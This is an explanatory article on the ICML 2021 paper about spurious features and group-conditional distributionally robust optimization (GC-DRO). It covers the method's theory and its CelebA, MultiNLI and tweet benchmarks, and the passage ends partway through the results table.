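# "Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift" by Chunting Zhou and co-authors (ICML 2021)

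## Spurious features and training for the worst group

*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, by Chunting Zhou, Xuezhe Ma, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig, is about classifiers that reach the right answer by relying on spurious features. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2021. Ma worked at the University of Southern California and the other three at Carnegie Mellon University. Zhou was later first author of LIMA, a 2023 paper on fine-tuning a language model with about a thousand examples.

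"Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift" argues that a biased selection of training inputs can be enough to make a model learn features that fail elsewhere, even when the labels are correct. A standard defence, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), trains a model to do well on whichever predefined group of examples it currently handles worst. Zhou and colleagues argue that group DRO can fail when the groups are the wrong ones.

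### Cows, camels and the average

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the background predicts the label in the training data almost as well as the animal does. The background is a spurious feature, meaning a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In the example on the paper's conference poster, cows on grass and camels in deserts make up 95% of the training photographs, and cows in deserts and camels on grass make up the other 5%.

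A classifier that looked only at the background would be right 95% of the time on photographs like these. It would also get every desert cow and every pasture camel wrong. Average accuracy hides that, so researchers in this field also report worst-group accuracy: they split the test photographs into four groups by animal and background, measure accuracy in each, and take the lowest figure. Here it is zero. (Zhou and colleagues call this measure robust accuracy.)

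Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss, where the loss ℓ is a penalty for a bad prediction on one example:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

That formula does not distinguish a rule about animals from a rule about scenery. If the scenery rule is easier to learn, the model can remove most of the loss by learning it, since only one photograph in twenty contradicts it.

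The skew in the photographs is a case of covariate shift, a change in how often inputs occur while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. A cow on a sand dune is still labeled a cow, but such photographs are rare. This kind of shift can create a strong correlation between the label and one part of the photograph, such as the background. Grass gives no information about the animal when all four pairings of animal and background are equally common, but in the skewed collection it is nearly enough to identify the animal.

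### Three tasks and their suspected shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues use one image task and two language tasks, and earlier researchers had found a likely shortcut in each.

The image task uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 162,770 of which are for training. The model must classify the person's hair as blond or dark, and the suspected shortcut is gender, because few of the blond people are men. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,387 blond men in the training set. Its ERM model reached 94.8% average accuracy on test photographs but 41.1% in the worst group. Yet the same model classified at least 99.9% of the *training* photographs correctly in every group. Large networks can apparently fit the rare examples without learning much from them that carries over to new faces. This complicates the explanation that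 ERM just neglects the minority, and it also matters for the remedy.

MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to classify whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The shortcut arose because crowd workers had to write one hypothesis of each kind for a premise, and a quick way to write a contradiction is to add a negation. In SNLI, an earlier dataset made the same way, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the contradiction written for it is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. They also trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise, and it got about 53%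 of MultiNLI right, while always guessing the most common label would get about 35%.

Zhou and colleagues count 14,834 training hypotheses that contain one of the four words. Of these, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the hypotheses that contain none. Negation is therefore informative, but a model that relies on it will make mistakes on entailed sentences that include "never".

The last task, toxic language detection, uses about 100,000 tweets that crowd workers labelled as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. (Zhou and colleagues credit the tweets to a survey by Fortuna and Nunes; Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trace them to a 2018 paper by Founta and colleagues.) The suspected shortcut is dialect. Both teams estimated each tweet's dialect with an automatic tool, and by Zhou and colleagues' counts about 60% of the tweets in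 African American English are labelled "abusive", compared with 18% of those the tool classes as White-aligned English. Models learn this association. A classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on these tweets wrongly flagged 26.0% of African American English tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of White-aligned ones. The ERM model on Zhou and colleagues' poster has an average accuracy of 79.7%, but only 34.3% on normal tweets in African American English.

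The tweets are a less clear-cut example than the cows, though. Sap and colleagues asked a new set of crowd workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. With no further information, 42.5% of the answers were yes; when the workers also saw the tweet's likely dialect, the figure was 33.1%. Some of the correlation therefore probably comes from the labels themselves and not only from which tweets the dataset contains, so this is not pure covariate shift. Worst-group accuracy on this task also measures agreement with labels that may be biased.

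### Training against an adversary

ERM prepares a model for one distribution, the one that produced the training data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares it for many. One can picture it as a game between two players. The model chooses its parameters, and an imaginary adversary answers with the test distribution on which those parameters do worst. The adversary can't choose just anything. It has to pick from a set Q, the uncertainty set, which the researcher fixes in advance. The model's aim is to keep the loss low even after the adversary has moved:

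minimize over θ: max over q in Q of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼q [ℓ(x, y; θ)]

DRO is attractive because, if the test distribution lies in Q, the model's expected loss on it can't be higher than this maximum. The choice of Q is therefore decisive. A narrow set may leave out the conditions the model will meet, and with a very wide one, the maximum may come from an implausible distribution.

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained language models on a mixture of restaurant reviews and newswire and tested them on reviews. When the adversary could concentrate on any sufficiently large set of sentences, the models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose above 80, because the worst case could consist entirely of garbled sentences. They got much better results by letting the adversary change only the mixture of topics. When reviews made up a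 tenth of the training text, that version's perplexity was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training.

Group DRO is this idea with groups in place of topics. The adversary may change how common each group is, but not the mix of examples inside a group. Write L_g(θ) for the expected loss in group g and q(g) for the weight the adversary gives that group. The objective becomes

minimize over θ: max over q in Q of Σ_g q(g) · L_g(θ)

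Zhou and colleagues follow Oren and colleagues in adding a cap:

q(g) ≤ p_train(g) / α, for every group g

Here p_train(g) is the group's share of the training data and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher sets. With α = 0.2, the adversary can make a group at most five times as common as it was in training. The table below shows the calculation for the cows and camels, with made-up losses.

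| Group | Training share | Loss | Cap at α = 0.2 | Adversary's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camels on pasture | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cows in desert | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Camels in desert | 0.45 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Cows on pasture | 0.50 | 0.1 | 2.50 | 0 |

The weights have to add up to 1, so caps above 1 have no effect. The average loss is 0.22 under the training shares and 0.55 under the adversary's weights, and group DRO tries to reduce the latter. If α were 1, every cap would equal the group's training share, so the weights would have to equal the training shares and the objective would be ERM again. If α were 0.01, the adversary could put all its weight on the camels on pasture.

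The cap stops the adversary from putting all the weight on a tiny group, but it also limits how much of the skew the reweighting can correct. Blond men make up about 0.85% of the CelebA training photographs. At α = 0.2, the value Zhou and colleagues use for that task, the adversary can raise their share of the weight to 4.3% at most, far below the 25% they would have if the four groups were equally common.

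### Two ways to run the game

By 2021, researchers had two main algorithms for group DRO. Both alternate between a small update to the model and an update to the adversary's weights.

The greedy algorithm of Oren and colleagues keeps a running average of the loss in each group. It ranks the groups from highest to lowest average loss and gives each in turn as much weight as its cap allows, until the weights sum to 1. The last column of the table shows the resulting weights. The algorithm then multiplies each example's effect on the model by q(g)/p_train(g), which is 5 for the two rare groups in the table, about 1.7 for camels in the desert and 0 for cows on pasture. A group can therefore jump from no influence to a fivefold weight when the ranking changes. Oren and colleagues found small values of α unstable in practice and set a minimum ratio of 0.1 so that no group dropped out.

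Sagawa and colleagues use exponentiated gradient instead, and they drop the cap. Any mixture of groups is then allowed, so the worst mixture is the single worst group. The algorithm moves towards it gradually. It multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of (step size × loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the weights start at 25% each, one step over all four groups, with a step size of 0.5 and the losses in the table, would change them to 39%, 30%, 16% and 15%. Sagawa and colleagues prove that their method converges when the loss is convex, which it isn't for neural networks, and they report that the greedy method was sometimes unstable and did worse.

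Zhou and colleagues disagree about the greedy method. They attribute its poor results to the earlier code, which averaged the loss within each group in a batch before applying the group's weight, and so gave too little weight to examples from large groups. When they weighted each example directly by q(g)/p_train(g), the greedy method did about as well as exponentiated gradient, at least with the right groups.

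Neither algorithm is enough for a large network. Once the network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in all groups, and the adversary has no high-loss group to upweight. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, where group DRO with standard settings had the same worst-group accuracy as ERM, 41.1%. A much stronger penalty on large parameters raised it to 86.7%, and stopping training after a single pass through the data raised it to 88.3%. The same changes lowered ERM's accuracy to 37.8% and 25.0%, so the gains came from combining them with group DRO.

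### When group labels are missing or noisy

All of this assumes a group label for every training example, but these labels are often missing. They cost money to collect, and when the groups are demographic, people may have good reason not to disclose them.

There was some evidence that group DRO can work with imperfect group labels. In a side experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses and smiling. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the four original groups, not far below the 86.7% it reached with the correct labels. However, these imperfect groups were fairly benign because there were many of them and lipstick is a good proxy for gender.

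Another option was to guess the groups from the data. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, observed that a network trained with ERM often separates subclasses internally even though it never saw labels for them. Their method, GEORGE, trains such a network, clusters the examples of each class by the features computed just before the final layer, and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. On CelebA this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%, while group DRO with the true group labels reached 89.3%. The gap seems to be due to poor clusters. The cluster that best matched blond men contained most of them, but only 14% of its examples were blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a separate pretrained image model, that share rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. The same change made results worse on their other datasets,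 so it was not possible to know in advance which features would give good groups.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, deal with group labels that contain errors. They want a classifier to be fair even when some of the recorded groups are wrong, for instance by recognizing true positives about equally well in every racial group. One of their methods takes an upper limit on how far each recorded group can differ from the true one, and enforces the fairness condition for every distribution within that limit. The other needs more detailed information, the probability of each true group given each recorded one, which a researcher might estimate from a small extra dataset that contains both.

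Wang and colleagues tested both methods on census and credit data after randomly scrambling between 10% and 50% of the group labels. Both met the fairness conditions on average at every noise level but made more classification errors, whereas trusting the noisy labels led to larger violations as the noise increased. With random scrambling, however, the experimenter knows how much noise there is. Zhou and colleagues object that a noise model is not readily available in practice, and they don't want to depend on finding good clusters either. Their alternative, group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), keeps the researcher's existing groups and lets the adversary reweight individual examples within them as well as the groups themselves.

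## What the paper proves, and why group DRO can fail

Zhou and colleagues base their case for reweighting inside groups on a definition of what a model should learn. They imagine an ideal distribution, p_ideal, in which every combination of spurious attribute and label is equally common. For the cows and camels, each of the four pairings of animal and background would make up 25% of the photographs. Formally, p_ideal is an equally weighted mixture of the distributions p(x | a, y), where p(x | a, y) is the distribution of inputs with attribute a and label y. No one can collect such a dataset, because a stands for every spurious factor at once, including those nobody has thought of, so p_ideal serves as a reference point.

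### Robust and spurious features

A statistic T(X) is anything that can be computed from the input X, such as the activations of a network's last hidden layer. It is *sufficient* for the label Y if knowing X as well as T(X) would not improve predictions of Y. It is *minimal* if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so it contains no information beyond what is needed to predict Y.

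A minimal sufficient statistic amounts to sorting the inputs into bins, where two inputs share a bin exactly when they have the same label probabilities p(Y | X = x). This follows because those probabilities are themselves a minimal sufficient statistic. *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states* (2011) includes a proof of this, and *Likelihood-Free Adaptive Bayesian Inference via Nonparametric Distribution Matching* (2025) has a similar result for Bayesian posteriors.

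Zhou and colleagues define the *robust features*, T_ideal, as the minimal sufficient statistic under the ideal distribution. A representation T′ contains *spurious features* if

H_ideal(T′ | T_ideal) > 0

Here H is conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about T′ once T_ideal is known. If a photograph from the ideal distribution shows a cow, the background is equally likely to be grass or desert, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. A representation that records the background therefore contains a spurious feature. The paper's example from language is the pair "Don't worry" and "Be calm", which mean the same thing although only one has a negation, so a sentence's meaning doesn't determine whether it contains a negation word.

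### Theorem 1 and the missing desert cows

The main theorem assumes that the training distribution differs from the ideal one by covariate shift alone. Let T_train be the minimal sufficient statistic under the training distribution. Theorem 1 is then

H_train(T_train | T_ideal) = 0

In words, anyone who knows the robust features of a training input can work out T_train exactly.

The proof first shows that T_ideal is also sufficient in training. Inputs that share a value of T_ideal have the same label probabilities under the ideal distribution, and under pure covariate shift this is also true in training. T_train is minimal, so it must be a function of every sufficient statistic, including T_ideal. Knowing T_ideal therefore leaves no uncertainty about T_train.

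This sounds like good news, but the entropy in the theorem is an average over training inputs only. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel in a desert. "Grass or desert" is then a perfectly good minimal sufficient statistic: it predicts the label without error and has only two values. It is also a function of the animal, so its entropy given the animal is zero, as the theorem requires. Under the ideal distribution, where half the cows stand in deserts, the same entropy is one bit. A model that had learned this statistic would have picked up a spurious feature and missed the robust one, and nothing in its training data would have counted against it. (Zhou and colleagues also demonstrate both kinds of failure with artificial sequences.)

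Corollary 1 covers the case in which training includes every input that can occur under the ideal distribution. T_train is then also the minimal sufficient statistic under the ideal distribution, so it is the robust statistic. T_train and T_ideal sort training inputs by the same label probabilities, so they produce the same bins. They can differ only on inputs that never occur in training, and in this case the ideal distribution has none.

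### How far the theory reaches

Theorem 1's assumption of pure covariate shift is stronger than it looks. A photograph of a man with light brown hair might be equally typical of the men labelled blond and the men labelled dark. Under the ideal distribution, the probability that its label is "blond" is 50%. In the CelebA training data, where 1,387 of the 68,261 men are blond, it is about 2%. Since p(Y | X) differs between the two distributions, Theorem 1 doesn't apply. More generally, when the spurious attribute is visible in the input and correlated with the label, changing the proportions of the attribute-label combinations leaves p(Y | X) unchanged only if each input determines its label.

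But if each input determines its label, the minimal sufficient statistic is just the label. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) points out more generally that the most compressed representation that still predicts the label perfectly is a copy of the label. The "robust feature" of a cow photograph is then the label "cow", which doesn't describe visual features such as horns or hooves.

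This makes the definition of a spurious feature very broad. Some camels have one hump and others two, so the label "camel" doesn't determine the number of humps. A representation that records this number therefore contains a spurious feature by the formal definition, even though counting humps is a sensible way to recognize a camel on any background. The definition covers surplus information whether or not a model relies on it, and whether or not its correlation with the label breaks down in other data.

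There is also a gap between minimal sufficient statistics and what networks learn. Zhou and colleagues do not study how ERM would find such a statistic, but an appendix connects the two through the information bottleneck, a method that looks for a representation T minimizing

−I(Y; T) + β · I(X; T)

The mutual information I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards predicting the label, and the second, with a positive weight β, penalizes keeping details of the input. Ordinary classifier training includes only the first term. To obtain the second, Zhou and colleagues treat the model as if it also defined a distribution over inputs, with p(x) proportional to p(T(x))^β. They also assume that the part of the network that turns T into a prediction can represent any function.

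As they acknowledge, classifiers usually don't model the inputs. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that ordinary training then corresponds to β = 0, which doesn't explicitly encourage compression. When they trained a network on handwritten digits this way, its hidden layer kept information about the images that was irrelevant to identifying the digit.

Zhou and colleagues fill the gap by citing evidence that networks compress anyway, in a late phase of training. One of the two works cited, the review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), describes that evidence as conflicting. The findings remain mixed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists a 2018 study that found no compression phase with ReLU (a common activation function), a 2019 study that found compression with ReLU when the input contained irrelevant information, and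 a 2023 study that found compression in a large image network. There is also a mathematical problem. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) shows that for continuous inputs, I(X; T) can be infinite for every deterministic sufficient statistic, in which case minimizing it does not identify the minimal ones.

### Why models fail when every combination is present

The three benchmarks are less extreme than a world without desert cows, because even their rare combinations occur. CelebA includes blond men. The rarest combination in MultiNLI, an entailed hypothesis with "nobody" or "nothing", occurs 215 times, and the rarest one among the tweets occurs 340 times. But Corollary 1 requires every possible input, not just every combination, and no image dataset contains every possible photograph. Even a dataset with perfectly balanced backgrounds is missing some photographs, so this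 alone can't explain why a skewed dataset causes trouble.

Other researchers have looked for the cause in the learning process. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ran an experiment that bears on the corollary. They made two copies of each image in a set, one with a mark that agreed with the label and one with a mark that disagreed. They then made a skewed version of the dataset by duplicating the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new inputs and changes no labels, so both datasets have the same minimal sufficient statistic, but networks trained on the skewed version relied more on the mark.

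Part of the explanation is in the first steps of gradient descent. All examples then have about the same loss, so each has about the same influence on the update. If a fraction p of them agree with the shortcut, the net push towards it is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.9 for the cows and camels, where p = 0.95. Later steps can reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut, but the updates shrink as the loss falls. In the linear models that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, this reliance fades only in proportion to 1/log(t), where t is the training time.

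Longer training doesn't necessarily help. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input features. One feature always gave the correct label. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, so the model could use it with smaller weights. The model classified every training example correctly, yet after 50,000 passes through the data its accuracy was still below 50% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for the majority and fitted the exceptions using random noise in the other 298 features. This may also explain why ERM fits the blond men in CelebA's training set but fails on new ones. Puli and colleagues give CelebA as a case where the best possible predictor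 would ignore gender.

Limited data are not essential either. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small network trained on fresh examples at every step. The correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, and a third input usually agrees with the label. Every possible input has a positive probability and there are no labelling errors, so the condition of Corollary 1 holds exactly. They prove that the network still learns the shortcut first. As the number of inputs grows, its accuracy on the exceptions tends to zero, even with about as many examples as would be enough to learn the rule if there were no shortcut. The proof requires the share of exceptions to tend to zero. When that share stays fixed, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule as well, without unlearning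 the shortcut.

Group DRO reweights the training data, which changes how much each input counts. As long as every weight stays positive, reweighting neither adds inputs nor changes their label probabilities, so the minimal sufficient statistic stays the same. If reweighting helps, it must be by changing what the network learns from the same inputs. Theorem 1 shows that covariate shift can hide the robust features, but it doesn't explain why group DRO would recover them.

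### Clean and imperfect partitions

Zhou and colleagues argue more informally that the uncertainty set should contain the ideal distribution, since training on that distribution would produce robust features. Whether it can depends on the groups. In a *clean partition*, each group holds exactly one combination of spurious attribute and label. In an *imperfect partition*, groups mix these combinations, and no weighting of the groups gives the ideal distribution.

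Their example has a binary attribute S, a binary label Y and two groups of equal size. The paper gives it as probabilities. With 200 examples per group, and S evenly split in each, the counts are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0, Y = 0 | 50 | 100 |
| S = 0, Y = 1 | 50 | 0 |
| S = 1, Y = 0 | 0 | 50 |
| S = 1, Y = 1 | 100 | 50 |

Overall, S and Y agree in 300 of the 400 examples. Giving more weight to the examples with S = 1 and Y = 0 would help stop a model from predicting Y = 1 whenever S = 1. But those examples are all in Group 2, and giving that group more weight also gives more weight to its 100 examples with S = 0 and Y = 0, which encourage the model to predict Y = 0 whenever S = 0.

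The algebra confirms that there is no way out. If Group 1 gets weight q and Group 2 gets 1 − q, then

P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5q

P(Y = 1 | S = 0) = q · 0.5 + (1 − q) · 0 = 0.5q

The difference is 0.5 whatever q is. If S were unevenly split within the groups, the difference could be smaller, but it would not vanish as long as both groups contained both values of S. Four clean groups, each weighted 25%, would solve the problem.

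### The CelebA groups

For their CelebA experiment, Zhou and colleagues deliberately built an imperfect partition whose two groups were meant to conflict in the same way. The table gives the counts for each group. The last column, calculated from those counts, shows the mix when Group 1 gets about 31% of the weight and Group 2 gets 69%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Share in the 31/69 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
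| Dark-haired men | 65,487 | 1,387 | 20.4% |
| Blond men | 0 | 1,387 | 1.8% |
| Dark-haired women | 22,880 | 48,749 | 71.3% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 0 | 6.5% |
| Total | 111,247 | 51,523 | 100% |

In this mix, 8.3% of the men and 8.3% of the women are blond, so gender and hair colour are independent. In the full training set, the figures are 2% and 24%. Two group weights are thus enough to remove the whole correlation, which was impossible in the example with S and Y. The mix is still far from the ideal distribution, in which each row would be 25%. Even with all the weight on Group 2, blond men would make up only 2.7%. The partition is therefore imperfect by the paper's definition, but its groups conflict less than those in the example that motivates the definition.

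Group DRO still does badly with these groups, and one likely reason is that the adversary weights groups by their loss, regardless of whether this makes hair color independent of gender. Blond men make up 2.7% of Group 2, which has about 35 dark-haired women for each blond man. Suppose the loss is 2.0 on blond men, 0.3 on blond women and 0.05 on everyone with dark hair. The average loss is then about 0.10 in both groups, so the adversary would barely favor Group 2. If it moved all the weight there, the model would train on data in which half the men and none of the women are blond, which would create a new shortcut in the opposite direction.

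### When the ideal distribution is out of reach

Zhou and colleagues state that the uncertainty set contains the ideal distribution when the groups are clean. This is true if the adversary may choose any group weights, the groups account for every spurious factor, and the training examples in each group are representative. It is not always true of the capped version they adopt. On CelebA with α = 0.2, blond men can receive at most 4.3% of the weight, which excludes the ideal distribution. Including it would require an α of 0.034 or less. Yet in their CelebA experiments, the capped and uncapped versions performed about equally well, and both did far better than ERM. Covering the ideal distribution is therefore a useful guide to choosing groups, but it isn't necessary for success.

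Even with the cap, the expected loss under the ideal distribution is at most 5.9 times the maximum that group DRO minimizes. This guarantee is looser than the one without the cap, but a model that makes the maximum very small will still have a small loss on the ideal distribution. The bound holds because the adversary can choose a mixture with 4.3% blond men and at least as much of each other group. The ideal distribution gives no group more than 5.9 times its weight in that mixture, and losses are never negative.

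The limit on blond men's weight is 4.3% with clean groups and 2.7% with the imperfect ones, a difference that seems too small to account for such different results. A more plausible explanation is that blond men have their own group in the clean partition, so a high loss on them raises their weight without also raising the weight of 35 times as many dark-haired women.

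## The GC-DRO method and its experimental tests

GC-DRO gives each training example its own weight in addition to its group's weight, so the adversary can upweight the blond men in CelebA without also upweighting the dark-haired women in the same group.

### The uncertainty set

Zhou and colleagues let the adversary choose group weights q(g) and, inside each group, a distribution q(x, y | g) over the examples. With N training examples in total and n_g of them in group g, the limits are

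q(g) ≤ p_train(g) / α

1/N ≤ q(x, y | g) ≤ 1 / (β · n_g)

The cap on q(g) is the same as in group DRO. Within a group of n_g examples, an equal share of the weight is 1/n_g, and the adversary can give an example up to 1/β times that share, or ten times at β = 0.1. At β = 1 no example can have more than an equal share, so all examples in a group have the same weight and GC-DRO becomes group DRO. The two caps multiply, so an example can count for at most 1/(αβ) times as much as in ordinary training.

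The lower limit of 1/N stops the adversary from dropping any example, and it restricts large groups more than small ones. As a fraction of an equal share, the limit is n_g/N, the group's share of the training data. In a group with 90% of the data, every example therefore keeps at least 90% of its equal share, which leaves little weight to move to the difficult ones. Zhou and colleagues wanted this because they meant to emphasize only a small subset of badly handled examples in a majority group. GC-DRO needs the data to be divided into groups, because if a single group held all the data, the lower limit would equal the equal share and the method would reduce to ERM.

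Within a group, the adversary does the most damage by giving the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses and the minimum to all the others. The weights must add up to 1, which fixes the fraction f of examples that get the maximum:

f = β · (N − n_g) / (N − β · n_g)

The adversary could also reweight individual examples freely, without groups. Besides the risk of implausible worst cases, Zhou and colleagues object that the resulting uncertainty set can be hard to optimize. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) ran into this problem in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. (Michel and Neubig also co-wrote the GC-DRO paper.) In that earlier work, the adversary is a second neural network that models the data distribution, and they had to replace the original objective with an approximation before training was stable. GC-DRO's adversary, by contrast,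 only has to sort a list of losses.

### What the extra weights can fix

In the example with S and Y, no group weights could remove the correlation. Example weights can. A quarter of each group breaks the pattern: 50 examples with S = 0 and Y = 1 in Group 1, and 50 with S = 1 and Y = 0 in Group 2. Suppose the adversary doubles their weight and reduces everyone else's to two thirds. Each group still has a total weight of 200, and the weighted counts become:

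| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, Y = 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| S = 0, Y = 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| S = 1, Y = 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| S = 1, Y = 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |

S and Y are now independent, and all four combinations are equally common. Any β up to 0.5 allows the doubling. Two thirds is above the lower limit, here one half.

The CelebA groups are harder to repair. Zhou and colleagues set β = 0.1 for them, which gives these weights:

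| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training data | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| Photographs with ten times an equal share | 3.4% (about 3,780) | 7.1% (about 3,640) |
| Weight of the others, relative to an equal share | 0.68 | 0.32 |

If all 1,387 blond men are among the 7.1% of Group 2 with the highest losses, their share of the group's weight rises from 2.7% to 26.9%. Even then, the adversary can't reach the ideal distribution, which has 25% blond men, all from Group 2, and 25% blond women, all from Group 1. Group 2 would need about 93% of the total weight to supply enough blond men, leaving only about 7% for Group 1. The highest share the adversary can give both at once is about 17% each.

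All of this depends on the right examples having high loss. A photograph of a blond man gets no extra weight if the model already classifies it correctly, and a mislabeled photograph may get ten times the weight it would have under equal weighting.

### The training algorithm

At each step, the algorithm draws a small batch of examples and updates the group weights with Oren and colleagues' greedy method. It then adjusts the model, multiplying each example's gradient by

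[q(g) / p_train(g)] · [n_g · q(x, y | g)]

which is the group's weight relative to its training share, times the example's weight relative to an equal share.

The example weights start out equal and change much less often, because re-ranking a large training set at every step would be slow and unstable. On CelebA and MultiNLI, Zhou and colleagues update them once per epoch (one pass through the training data). On the smaller tweet dataset, they update them only when worst-group accuracy on the validation data drops, which they found more stable. Each update sorts the examples in every group by a running average of their losses, assigns the maximum and minimum weights, and clears the running averages used to compute the group weights.

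The pseudocode in Zhou and colleagues' published version contains a slip that anyone implementing the method should watch for. The number of examples that get the maximum weight should be f · n_g, but the pseudocode has N − n_g in the denominator instead of the N − β · n_g given in the text. The pseudocode's expression simplifies to β · n_g, or 10% of each CelebA group, so the weights would no longer add up to 1. Group 1's total would be about 62% too high and Group 2's about 28% too high. The larger group would therefore gain the most, which is the opposite of what the lower limit is for.

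### Two rules that a network failed to learn

In a small experiment on ERM alone, Zhou and colleagues generated sequences of three to six chunks, each with a few random letters between two whole numbers from 1 to 10. A chunk's value is the second number minus the first, or zero if the result is negative. The label is the last digit of the sum of these values. They trained a one-layer LSTM, a network that reads sequences, to predict the label.

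In one version, the second number in the last chunk was always the larger during training, so the network never saw the zero rule apply there. It saw the rule apply many times in the other chunks and could have carried it over. Accuracy was 99.93% on test sequences like the training ones but 14.68% on sequences where the last chunk needed the zero rule, so the network had missed a robust feature. Accuracy this low would be explained if the network just subtracted in the last chunk, since its answer would then be right only when the two numbers were equal. That happens in about 18% of such cases if all pairs are equally likely.

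In the other version, a special string of letters marked one chunk of every training sequence, and the value of that chunk alone always gave the label. The network learned this spurious feature instead of the sum. It scored 100% when the marker was present and 10.26% when the letters were random, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

These sequences meet the conditions of Theorem 1 better than the benchmarks do, because each input fully determines its label. But the training data contained no exceptions to either shortcut, so group DRO and GC-DRO had no such examples to upweight. The experiment therefore supports the paper's account of how ERM fails, but doesn't test whether either method fixes the failure.

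### The benchmark results

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18, a pretrained image network, on CelebA, and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI and the tweets. They compared GC-DRO with ERM, both versions of group DRO, and resampling, which draws training examples from every group equally often. They measured each method's worst-group accuracy on the clean groups of the test data, regardless of which groups the method used in training. For the tweets, they followed Michel and colleagues in merging test groups of fewer than 100 examples.

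The imperfect CelebA partition uses the two groups from the weight calculation above. For MultiNLI, Zhou and co-authors also designed conflicting groups. Group 1 contains every hypothesis without a negation word. Group 2 combines contradictions that have "nobody" or "nothing" with entailed and neutral hypotheses that have "no" or "never". Group 3 combines contradictions that have "no" or "never" with entailed and neutral hypotheses that have "nobody" or "nothing". Group 3 has 9,897 contradictions and only 466 other examples, so raising its weight mostly strengthens the link between negation and contradiction. The tweets have a less contrived partition, with one group for each of four dialect categories.

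Zhou and colleagues report the following accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Task and method | Worst group, clean partition | Average, clean | Worst group, imperfect partition | Average, imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | | | | |
| ERM | 40.14 ± 0.99 | 95.92 | 40.14 ± 0.99 | 95.92 |
| Resampling | 86.81 ± 1.26 | 92.72 | 44.17 ± 1.15 | 95.58 |
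| Group DRO (exponentiated gradient) | 86.11 ± 1.96 | 92.33 | 42.92 ± 0.91 | 95.82 |
| Group DRO (greedy) | 88.19 ± 2.31 | 92.65 | 45.97 ± 1.73 | 95.81 |
| GC-DRO | 88.75 ± 0.82 | 92.92 | 82.85 ± 1.54 | 89.32 |
| **MultiNLI** | | | | |
| ERM | 70.84 ± 2.47 | 86.18 | 70.84 ± 2.47 | 86.18 |
| Resampling | 67.02 ± 2.43 | 85.72 | 67.26 ± 1.63 | 85.22 |
| Group DRO (exponentiated gradient) | 77.88 ± 1.36 | 85.16 | 69.66 ± 1.98 | 84.96 |
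| Group DRO (greedy) | 75.14 ± 3.96 | 85.82 | 70.34 ± 2.19 | 86.02 |
| GC-DRO | 77.82 ± 1.45 | 85.04 | 75.32 ± 0.93 | 84.82 |
| **Tweets** | | | | |
| ERM | 34.30 ± 1.83 | 79.70 | 34.30 ± 1.83 | 79.70 |
| Resampling | 55.44 ± 4.69 | 72.04 | 26.10 ± 4.11 | 80.66 |
| Group DRO (exponentiated gradient) | 55.98 ± 1.67 | 70.06 | 35.20 ± 2.24 | 79.58 |
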